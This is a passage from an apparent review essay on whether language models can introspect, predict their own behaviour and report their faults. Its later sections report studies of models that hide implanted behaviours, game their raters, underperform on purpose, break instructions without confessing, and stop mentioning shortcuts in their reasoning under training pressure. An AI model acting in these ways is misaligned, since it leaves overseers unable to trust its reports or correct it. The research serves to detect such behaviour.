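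The direction of a disturbance matters as well as its size. An attention head compares its query with the keys at other positions, so it picks up only the part of a change that lines up with the query. If the query is (1, 0), changing a key by (4, 3) raises their dot product by 4, while an equally large change of (0, 5) has no effect. Zou and colleagues found that well-located concepts changed the keys only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as poorly located ones, but the part of the change that lined up with the gate heads' queries was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large.

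Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how the gap between the information in a model's activations and what the model reports changes during training. They altered one of nine sentences while OLMo 3 32B read them, then asked the model which one they had altered. They also trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

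| Version of the model and layer of the injection | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens, first layer | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model, first layer | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model, layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Guessing would also be right 11.1% of the time, so the early model did no better than chance, while the probe was almost perfect. This comparison favours the probe, which had learned from 288 labelled examples while the model had none. The model may also have been too early in its training to follow the question. The last row is more informative, because the same released model does well when the injection comes earlier.

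The probe also found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time before training, when the model's weights were still random and it could not have learned to monitor itself. The ordinary flow of information between positions is therefore enough to leave a trace of where the disturbance was. Training then seems to teach the model to turn this trace into an answer, although Rubin and colleagues note that the model may use different information from the probe.

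The base model located sentences well without DPO, whereas Macar and colleagues found that OLMo needed DPO to tell injected runs from normal ones. These results are compatible, because a model choosing one of nine sentences doesn't have to decide whether an injection occurred.

### Self-monitor or alarm

Lindsey's fourth criterion for introspection excludes reports that directly translate a state into words. In the ten-word task, direct translation would simply make the label "7" more likely after a disturbance at position 7. If that were the whole mechanism, the model should answer "7" when its router heads are given their outputs from an injection at position 7. But the last row of Zou and colleagues' results shows that the models mostly answer "none" when the gate heads have their normal values. Zou and colleagues conclude that the model processes the location signal and separately regulates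 whether to express it. They consider this indirect evidence of metacognition in a functional sense, and accept that anomaly detection could be its first stage.

The argument counts against the simplest kind of translation. But a critic can accept every part of the circuit and still call it an anomaly detector. A fire alarm may have one circuit that rings a bell and another that lights a lamp for the affected floor. If an electrician disconnects the bell circuit, the bell stays silent while the lamp still shows the location, but this wouldn't be evidence that the alarm represents its own states. Similarly, the gate and router heads could amount to the threshold rule that Singh and colleagues describe, plus a pointer to the location.

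The gates' responses to ordinary text support the critic's view. Gemma's strongest gate is active just before emphatic negatives, as in "can't say no" or "a strict no-no". It seems to represent that the word "no" is likely to come next, which is a fact about the text, not about the model's own processing.

To test whether the models were merely detecting anomalies, Zou and colleagues injected random directions as large as the concept vectors. The models reported positions about as rarely as when nothing had been injected. If they were detecting any large disturbance, they should have reported positions more often. However, the researchers had selected concepts that were easy to locate and had not screened the random directions in this way. Models can locate random directions in other settings. Half of Rubin and colleagues' injections were random, so the 89.6% accuracy in their best setting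 means that the model located at least 79% of the random ones. Their question offered no "none" option, which made the task easier.

Singh and colleagues ask for evidence of a second-order process separable from the first-order one, and cite Macar and colleagues' work as a first step. In both circuits, the known parts all serve the task of reporting an injection. In a stronger test, researchers would give the model some other task, such as a sum, disturb its computation, and look for a component that registers the disturbance. They would then patch that component in both directions. Switching it on in a normal run should make the model doubt or recheck a correct sum, while switching it off in a disturbed run should remove the doubt but leave the sum wrong. A component that affects only the model's answer about injected thoughts would have neither effect.

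The component should also respond to other kinds of damage, such as noise, but not when only the prompt is strange. Passing the second test wouldn't be enough, because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a model could recognize some sign of an injection without monitoring itself. Macar and colleagues came across a suitable prompt for this test. They numbered their trials from 1 to 10 because some higher numbers caused false reports. With the words "Trial 30" in the prompt, Gemma reliably reported a thought about apples when nobody had injected anything. If the gates' activity drops in that case too, wording alone can set off the mechanism.

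## How well models predict and explain their own behaviour

Injecting a concept gives researchers a known fact to check a model's report against, but it also puts the model in a state it would rarely reach in ordinary use. Other studies leave the activations unchanged and compare the model's description of itself with something researchers can measure, such as the answer it goes on to give, the factors that influence its choices, or whether it was right. These facts are closer to what a user wants from a self-diagnosis, but a model may describe them correctly using only information available to anyone else, either general knowledge or a record of its behaviour.

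### Predicting its own answer

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. A typical question was "Suppose someone asked you to name an animal. What would the second character of your answer be?" In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to name an animal. If it answered "panda", the correct prediction was "a". The researchers fine-tuned each model on many such examples drawn from its own behaviour.

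A correct prediction means little on its own, because many models may give the same answer. The researchers therefore trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicted itself better, it must have had some advantage beyond those records. Llama 3 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, after training on Llama's answers, predicted them correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned a model further to change its behaviour, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour, even though this fine-tuning contained no questions about hypothetical answers.

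The method worked for simple questions but failed on more complex tasks and on questions unlike those in the training examples. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a model could succeed by simulating itself. For example, it could work out "panda" during the forward pass, extract the second letter and output only that. This would count as privileged access, but not as the second-order computation that Singh and colleagues also require.

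A faulty model could therefore do well on this test. If damage made a model answer "horse" whenever someone asked for an animal, its simulation would also produce "horse". It would correctly predict "o" as the second letter without detecting the fault.

### Whether another model does as well

Llama and GPT-4o differ in design and training data, as well as in which one is predicting itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a model may predict itself best simply because no other model resembles it as closely. A fair test would compare its predictions with those of a near copy.

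They ran such a test on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, using questions about grammar. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can measure its preference between two sentences without asking it anything. They measured this preference as the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities, which is about 3 if "The keys are here" is 20 times as probable as "The keys is here". They also asked each model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. They then correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. Some of the models differed only in the random weights from which their training had started.

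The models did well at grammar whether measured by their answers or by their probabilities, so they had understood the questions. But on the 294 sentence pairs where the models differed, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. An experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result.

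Song, Mahowald and Hu tested only open models and did not train them for the task, so they accept that a larger, closed model might do better. Binder and colleagues did train their models, which could also explain why they found an advantage in self-prediction. Based on the two studies, Lindsey thinks models do predict themselves better than they predict others, because each has access to the abstractions it has learned. But he doesn't think the results demonstrate any explicit awareness of how the model processes information.

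However, training doesn't always produce the advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with 8 billion weights, one Qwen and one Llama, to judge claims about how a model's behaviour would change if its prompt were different. Each model was trained on claims about itself and, in a separate run, on claims about the other. Training improved the predictions substantially, even for investigations they had not encountered. But the model trained on claims about the other did just as well as the one trained on claims about itself, so the improvement seems to have come from the examples.

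*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would show various behaviours. When models had only an abstract description of the behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measurements. The correlation rose to 0.19 when models received a record of their past behaviour, and to 0.24 when they could read the exact test questions. At a correlation of 0.24, a linear fit accounts for about 6% of the variation. Measurement noise limited how well any method could do, but the models typically reached less than a third of that limit.

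Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the models' behaviour from the same records better than the models themselves did, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19. The models also predicted their behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's. These results favour learning how a model tends to behave by keeping a record of its behaviour and giving it to a capable outsider.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which gave predictor models an explanation of a model's answer and measured how much it helped them predict that model's behaviour. The model's own explanations helped more than those from other models, even stronger models. Some models might have benefited from access to their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any before answering, also had an advantage.

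However, the explanations from other models came from different model families, so the comparison doesn't rule out similarity between the explaining model and the explained model as the cause. A sibling model with the same design and training data might have explained the answers just as well. Without that comparison, the result is good evidence that self-explanations contain useful information but weaker evidence that this information comes from introspection.

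### Predicting labels taken from activations

Researchers can also have a model predict its own activations. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their brain activity and learn to change it. They ran sentences through a model, averaged the activations for each sentence, and labelled the sentence 1 or 0 depending on how far the average pointed along a chosen direction.

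Suppose the direction is (1, −1) and the threshold is zero. A sentence with the average activation (2, 1) scores 2 − 1 = 1 and gets the label 1, while one with (1, 3) scores 1 − 3 = −2 and gets the label 0. The model reads a series of labelled sentences, without being told what the labels mean, and must then label a new one.

Ji-An and colleagues used sentences that described moral or immoral acts. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on the direction in its activations that best separated the two kinds, and on directions along which the activations varied most, whatever those represented. The model became more accurate as it read more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and among the others it did better on those that accounted for more of the variation. It did much worse than an ideal observer of the activations would have. The researchers concluded that models can monitor a small part of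 their internal activity.

A model might succeed without monitoring its activations, because they depend on the sentence, which it can read. If the label 1 mostly goes to sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", the model only has to work out that 1 means bad behaviour. Singh and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the moral labels before using them to find a direction. The new direction still defined labels from the model's activations, but those labels were unrelated to morality. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the more common label.

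Another possible explanation for this result is that directions found from shuffled labels account for little of the variation in the activations. Ji-An and colleagues had already found that directions accounting for less variation were harder to report. In a second control that avoids this problem, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the average of the word vectors that enter the model's first layer. This average contains no information about word order or anything the model computes later, yet the classifier predicted the labels for the directions of greatest variation at least as well as the model did.

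Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a task from *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026). A model that knows the capital of France reads a text claiming that the capital is Rome. The researchers measure how strongly the model's layers represent "Paris" and "Rome" and sort the results into three groups. The model must learn from examples to predict the right group. Gemma 3 27B did so 48% of the time for the strength of the true answer. A classifier given only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time, although it had no access to the text that created the conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on something as simple as how common the names are.

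Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had also injected the pattern for the false answer and found that the model's predictions changed accordingly, which they took as evidence that the model monitors its beliefs. But if the model was predicting the group from the two names, strengthening one of those names inside it would also change the prediction. The controls show that these results aren't evidence that models have access to their activations, though they don't prove that models lack this access or that no task of this kind could require it.

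### Explaining how it added two numbers

A model may predict its answer correctly and still misdescribe how it reached that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear example. It traced the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model added 36 and 59. The model used several paths in parallel. One produced a rough estimate, with a feature for sums near 92. Another computed the last digit of the sum, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

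When the researchers asked Claude how it had solved the addition problem, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1 to the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way to add within a forward pass because those texts don't show how to do that. Someone who knew how people add could have written the same explanation without access to the model.

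Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, so it could have missed a carrying step. But the two paths the researchers found are enough to produce the answer, and Claude mentioned neither in its explanation.

Models sometimes describe their own computation accurately. When Claude wrote out its steps for a problem involving the square root of 0.64, researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of it. Both explanations read as normal descriptions of arithmetic, so a user could not have told from the wording which one matched the computation.

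### Reporting the weights behind a decision

The addition example leaves open whether models can ever report how they make a decision when general knowledge can't supply the answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, each facing one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute.

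The weights determine every choice. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height, −60 for floor area and zero for everything else, so that he likes high ceilings and small homes. On a scale from 0 to 1, condo A scores 0.9 for ceilings and 0.7 for area, and condo B scores 0.4 and 0.1. Their totals are

A: 80 × 0.9 − 60 × 0.7 = 30, and B: 80 × 0.4 − 60 × 0.1 = 26,

so Macbeth chooses A. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 such choices for each character. The training examples contained the options and the choice but never the weights.

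To measure what the models had learned, the researchers had them make new choices and estimated the weights that best explained those choices. The estimates correlated with the original random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to consider a choice but report only how heavily they weighted each attribute, so the models had no choices of their own to reread. The table compares these reports with the weights estimated from the models' choices.

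| Model's training and the choices it reported on | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| No added training, random preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on choices, random preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained on accurate reports, random preferences | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Trained on choices, the model's existing preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Also trained on accurate reports, the model's existing preferences | 0.71 | 0.70 |

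In the control (first row), models without the new preferences could not guess them from common sense, so the 0.54 and 0.50 in the second row must come from something the models learned with the preferences. The accuracy is moderate, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation. The third row gives results for characters whose weights had not appeared in the reporting examples. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result for people on a comparable task is a correlation of about 0.80.

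The last two rows, which cover existing preferences, are weaker evidence of self-knowledge. An assumption that most people like quiet homes could influence both a model's choices and its reports, making them agree even if the model doesn't examine how it chooses. This explanation doesn't work for the earlier rows because their weights were random.

Earlier work had shown that models can describe broad tendencies they acquired in fine-tuning, such as a liking for risk. Plunkett and colleagues extend this to numerical descriptions, but they don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose as Macbeth does may also have taught the model to describe Macbeth as someone who likes high ceilings, and it could later retrieve this description without inspecting any decision. Singh and colleagues call the study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but add that it concerns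 stable preferences, not what happens in a single forward pass.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the weights that drive a model's decisions after it has learned to report them. For example, they could edit the model so that its choices no longer depended on ceiling height. If its report changed too, the report would depend on the decision process. If it still gave ceilings a weight of 80, it would be repeating what it had learned about Macbeth. A fault in a deployed model is also a change of this later kind, so the distinction matters for diagnosis.

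### Knowing when it is likely to be wrong

Users often want to know whether to trust a model's answer. To study this, researchers compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right. A model is calibrated if the two match at every level of confidence. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and is 90% confident in 50 of its answers and 60% confident in the other 50. A calibrated model would get about 45 of the first group and 30 of the second right. If this model gets 40 and 20 right, its accuracy is 80% and 40%, so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second, or 15 on average.

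The model's confidence is still useful because its more confident answers are more often right, with an AUROC of about 0.71 for separating right answers from wrong ones. A second model might get the same 60 of 100 answers right but state 60% confidence every time. That second model would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and its confidence wouldn't help a user choose which answers to check.

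In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. Models could also judge, with some success, whether an answer they had proposed was true. The researchers then trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they would know the answer. The estimates worked well for familiar kinds of question but were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

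Later results are mixed. Plunkett and colleagues cite 2024 work that found models' confidence judgements accurate, and a 2025 study of medical reasoning that found them less accurate. The more recent figures in *Strangers to Themselves* concern behaviour in general rather than right and wrong answers, but they also suggest that a model that reads a question in advance can predict only moderately well how it will respond.

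Anthropic's circuit study helps explain the successes and the failures. In Claude, a circuit that leads to "I don't know" is active by default. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress this circuit and Claude answers. When asked about "Michael Batkin", an unknown person, Claude declines to answer. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, Claude said that Batkin plays chess.

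The same thing can happen without any intervention if Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. The features respond to familiarity, which usually but not always accompanies knowledge. People make this mistake too. Singh and colleagues cite research in which people used cues such as familiarity, rather than the memory itself, to judge how well they would remember something.

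Long tasks should be harder to forecast than single questions, because small errors in confidence compound over many steps. If a task has 50 steps and a model completes each correctly 99% of the time, it completes the whole task without an error 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time. At 98% per step, it does so 36% of the time. A model that estimates its per-step accuracy at 99% when it is actually 98% would therefore overestimate its chance of completing the task without an error by about 24 percentage points. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, so a real agent may do better.

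A model might predict which animal it would name by simulating its answer internally, but it can't simulate a long task this way. The outcome may depend on hundreds of tool results that don't exist yet, and working through the task internally would take far more than one forward pass. If self-simulation explains why Binder and colleagues' method succeeds on simple tasks, we would expect the method to fail on complex ones, as it did.

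Trial runs can sometimes replace a model's forecast of its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* also generated new scenarios, ran the models on them and used the results to predict their behaviour in other scenarios. This method used the most resources and predicted poorly on average, with a correlation of 0.14. But the correlation was 0.56 for agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions while carrying out a task. Testing a model in similar situations may therefore be worth the extra resources for this kind of failure.

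### Predicting an error without knowing its cause

A model needs much less information to predict an error than to explain one. It can base a prediction on any sign that tends to accompany errors, such as an unfamiliar name, a long calculation or several answers that seem equally likely. Some of these signs are in the question, where another model could find them too. Plunkett and colleagues therefore argue that accurate confidence judgements don't establish that a model knows its own internal operations. Such judgements could come from its internal states, but also from common sense or from reading its own output.

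Developers also train models differently for the two tasks. They can check whether an answer was right and train a model's confidence to match, but they can rarely check an explanation against the model's computation, so training mostly rewards explanations that people find plausible. Geiping notes that most calibration training uses correctness, which an observer can establish from outside the model.

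The sum 36 + 59 shows how much a model's ability to predict its own behaviour can differ from its ability to explain it. Suppose the path for rough estimates produces 82 instead of 92, while the path for the last digit correctly produces 5. The model then answers 85, the closest number to 82 that ends in 5. A low stated confidence may well have been right, because the model often makes mistakes when it adds without writing out the steps.

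If someone then asks what went wrong, the model will probably answer that it forgot to carry the 1. This is false, because the model never used carrying and the fault was in its estimate. The explanation is still convincing, because a person who adds 6 and 9, writes down the 5 and forgets the 1 also gets 85. An engineer would be right to check the sum because of the low confidence, but if they trusted the explanation, they would look for the fault in a step that did not exist.

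## Training models to report their states and faults

Some facts about a model are easier to establish than how it computed an answer. Researchers know which concept they injected, which expert the router selected and what habit they trained into a model, and they can often tell whether an answer broke an instruction. They can use these facts as labels to train a model to report them.

Even without such training, models sometimes describe tendencies they acquired in fine-tuning. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. Models trained to make risky economic choices described themselves as risk-seeking, and one trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure.

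Language models are unreliable at describing behaviours that have been implanted in them. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and at every size the models described their implanted behaviours correctly in fewer than 10% of answers. A developer who didn't already know the behaviour would have trouble picking out the correct answers.

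### Detecting injected concepts

The most direct approach is to train a model on Lindsey's question about injected thoughts, which Claude Opus 4.1 answered correctly about 20% of the time at best. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, did this with DeepSeek-7B, an open model that had usually replied that it could not detect thoughts. For each of 40 concepts, the software added the concept vector about two thirds of the way through the model, only on the last token of the prompt. The correct answer was "I detect an injected thought about" followed by the concept. Half the examples had no injection, and the correct answer to those was that the model detected nothing. One of the five prompts was "Run an internal diagnostic. Are there any foreign concepts?"

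Fine-tuning of this kind minimizes a loss. For each token of the correct answer, the loss is

−ln(*p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that token. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3.

Fonseca Rivera then tested 20 concepts that the training had not included. The model detected 95% of the injections at every strength. It also named the right concept in 85% of trials at the lowest strength, but in only 55% at the highest, partly because strong injections made it repeat "I detect" over and over. Before training, it had succeeded in 1 of 240 trials and given 4 false alarms in 60 trials without an injection. After training, it gave no false alarms in 60 trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

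The model can't have worked out the answer by rereading its own words, because the prompt is identical with and without an injection and the two possible answers differ from the second word onward. But Fonseca Rivera does not claim that the model represents the injection as a fact about itself. The model may have learned to translate a pattern in its activations into a fixed sentence.

An expanded version, Rivera and Africa's *Steering Awareness*, covers seven open models. The best one detected 95.5% of unseen concepts and named 71.2%, with no false alarms. Detection failed when vectors were produced by other methods and pointed in directions unlike those in training. The training also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. Detecting an injection didn't help the models resist it, so a model could report the injection and still give an answer distorted by it.

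*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* avoids yes-or-no questions, which give misleading results in small models. The researchers injected a concept into one of ten sentences and trained the model to predict that sentence's number. They averaged accuracy over many layers and injection strengths; random guessing would score 10%. After training, the smallest Llama model was the most accurate. Accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6% in the model with 1 billion weights, from 14.4% to 34.7% in the one with 3 billion, and from 16.8% to 28.3% in the one with 8 billion.

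The results depended heavily on the choice of training examples. The smallest model reached only 28.2% when the researchers always injected at the same layer instead of a random one, and 14.9% when they trained it on random noise, which resembles real damage more than a concept does.

*IFT* also presents evidence that the skill carries over to a task the model wasn't trained on, deciding which of two sentences received the stronger injection. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%. At the best combination of layer and strength, its accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so it seems to have learned something. The average is more relevant to an engineer looking for an unknown fault, though, because the engineer can't choose the layer where the fault occurs.

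### Reporting the router's choices

Injected concepts are artificial, and a model may never encounter one in use. Geiping trains models to report states that occur in every ordinary run, such as which expert a layer ranked highest for a word, or which token the model considered third most likely to come next. Another question asks how uncertain the model was about the next token. The correct answer is the entropy of its prediction,

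*H* = −Σ *p* · log₂(*p*),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.5 bits. If it is certain of one token, the entropy is 0.

Training changes the states that the model is learning to report, so recorded labels can become outdated. Suppose the router sends "cat" to expert 12 when a researcher records the label. A few hundred training steps later, the weights have changed and the router sends "cat" to expert 40. Training on the stored label would now teach the model to answer 12, although nothing in its current computation corresponds to that answer. The model could reduce its loss only by learning that 12 is a common answer for "cat", which anyone could learn from a list of past labels.

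Geiping therefore stores no labels. The software reads the correct answer from the same forward pass used to compute the loss. In a second stage, the model answers in free conversation, and after every training step the software updates the copy of the model that generates the answers.

Even with fresh labels, the model can often guess the answer from the word alone, because the router may send "cat" to expert 12 most of the time. To discourage such guessing, the software keeps a running table of the most common answer for each word and question. When the table's answer is correct, the example gets only a tenth of the usual weight. If the table is right for 70 examples out of 100, the other 30 then make up 81% of the total weight (30/37) instead of 30%.

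The main model, a small mixture-of-experts model (LFM2.5-8B-A1B), learned to answer most kinds of question and kept its general abilities. It could answer questions about words further back in the conversation than those it was asked about in training, and about its routing while it gave an earlier answer about routing. Models from three other families also learned to report their routing, but how well they did so for their own earlier replies varied widely.

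The model could learn which expert received the most routing weight, but not what percentage that expert received. This was the clearest failure, and it would be a drawback for diagnosis because a gradual fault might change the percentage long before it changed the ranking.

Geiping also devised a test in which the text doesn't reveal the answer. It uses near-ties between two experts, where rounding can send the same text to one expert when the server processes it alone and to the other when it is in a batch. A model that read the actual decision should change its answer when the decision changes. The trained model usually named one of the two experts, but when the decision changed, it was effectively guessing between them.

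This result suggests that the model had learned to estimate the router's preferences rather than to read its decision. The difference in scores may have been too small to register, as Geiping suggests, but the choice of expert also changes what the model computes next, so later layers could have contained some trace of it. In a more favourable experiment, Geiping forced changes in the routing, and the models' reports matched the new routing more often than chance, except when he replaced the leading expert with a random one. The reports therefore depend partly on internal states, but they are least reliable when a state differs from what the text would suggest, as it does with a hidden fault.

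### Adapters that describe fine-tuning

Developers often want to know about a model's lasting tendencies, such as a habit it acquired by accident in fine-tuning. Shenoy and colleagues made hundreds of fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. One copy downplayed fire risks, and another introduced errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter to make any of these copies describe its own behaviour.

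The adapter adds a small correction to the model's matrices. Where a layer normally multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, the layer with the adapter computes

*Wx* + *BAx*,

where *B* and *A* are much smaller than *W*. If *W* has 8,000 rows and columns, it contains 64 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain only 256,000. Because every copy gets the same adapter and the same questions, any systematic difference between the copies' answers must come from their own weights.

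The training examples pair general questions about unusual behaviour with correct first-person descriptions, and the loss is again −ln(*p*) for each token. A second stage uses direct preference optimization to discourage invented behaviours. A grading model scores the adapter's descriptions from 1 to 10. Training then makes descriptions that score at least 7 more likely relative to ones scoring at least 2 points lower.

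Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to admit them. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once. An auditing agent given the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% when given the next-best tool. Both standards are lenient, because a model could pass the first with one correct answer among many wrong ones, and the agent could make ten guesses.

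The adapter was better at revealing symptoms than causes. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to an open replica of the model with 52 odd preferences and a hidden goal of getting high scores from the programs that rated it. Over 100 questions, the replica's answers disclosed 16 of the preferences, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never mentioned the goal. They also tested nine models that had learned to comply with encoded harmful requests. For seven of them, an automatic summary of the answers identified the loss of refusals at least once, though the answers never mentioned the encoding.

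The main weakness is that the adapter invents faults, usually ones from its training examples. Two test models deliberately underperformed on some tasks, and with the adapter they reported this kind of behavior in 33.0% of their answers. Other misaligned models, which did not underperform, did so in 15.8% of theirs. If one model in 20 underperformed, a single such report would raise the probability that a given model was underperforming only from 5% to about 10%.

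The training examples also affect what the adapter fails to report. Including harmless role-play reduced correct reports of one group of harmful behaviours from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to describe anything harmful. The adapter was also worse at reporting behaviours that the original model already had. When the original model had two behaviours throughout the adapter's training, correct reports of them fell from 22% to 8% and from 26% to 10%.

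Researchers had deliberately implanted all of these behaviours. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, instead studied side effects of fine-tuning. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published and gave each one 1,523 safety prompts. A grading model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with a harmful request. If the average for cyberattacks was 1.9 in the original model and 2.4 after fine-tuning, the model had become riskier in that category. The adapter had to make the model report such changes.

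Yoshida and colleagues also built an adapter that processes the original model's output and the change from fine-tuning separately at each layer. The table gives average scores for two model families. These scores combine accuracy with F1, which here gives rare and common labels equal weight.

| What was new in the test | Always giving the most common label | Probe | Standard adapter | New adapter |
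|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned models | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| The safety categories | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| Both | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

When both the models and the categories were new, the standard adapter scored barely higher than a rule that always gives the most common label. The new adapter did better, but mostly on Qwen. On Gemma it identified the direction of the change 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the rule. A probe was competitive throughout, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't establish a practical advantage for adapters. But adapters can also describe a change in words, and both did much better at this than the fine-tuned models without one.

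### Confessions

A user may care more about whether a model cut corners in the answer they just received than about its general tendencies. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-5 Thinking. After its main answer, the model writes a separate confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. The researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line, except that the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for its misbehaviour.

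Suppose a model earns 1 point for a main answer that secretly broke a rule, and 1 point for a confession that the grader accepts as honest. Let *q* be the probability that the grader accepts a false denial. An honest confession earns 2 points in total, while a denial earns 1 + *q* on average, so confessing earns more whenever *q* is below 1. If the model lost the point for its main answer by confessing, an honest confession would earn only 1 point, while a denial would still average 1 + *q*, which is never less.

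In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that models broke an instruction and then failed to confess with an average probability of 4.4%. Taken literally, this is a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the models broke instructions. It would be about 9% if they did so in half of the tests, and 22% if they did so in a fifth.

*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that honesty is probably the easiest strategy for today's models but doubts that this will last. A confession that nothing went wrong can be as hard to verify as the original answer. In the example above, *q* would then be close to 1. If *q* were 0.98, honesty would earn only 0.02 points more than denial, which might be too little to influence training.

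An honest confession can also be inaccurate, since a model that misread an instruction may sincerely report having followed it. Confessions would be more useful as self-diagnosis if they regularly included facts that a careful reader of the same conversation could not find, such as a doubt the model never wrote down.

### What can corrupt a report

If training penalizes a model for what it reports, the reports may disappear while the behaviour continues. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The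 share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. It left about 11 of the 100 unmentioned at the start and about 46 of the 126 at the end. A developer who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model had improved. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty was probably the cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

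Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The models could have learned to conceal things as a result, which makes their written reasoning weaker evidence, but the error doesn't show that they did.

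*Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin, describes a method from the company Scale that teaches models to admit when a hint in the prompt has influenced them. For example, the prompt might say that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. The researchers then rewarded models for giving the answer in the hint, even when it was wrong. All the models learned to exploit the hints, but those first trained to admit a hint's influence almost always admitted it. The researchers knew where to look because they had planted the hints, but they would rarely know this about a shortcut that a model discovers for itself.

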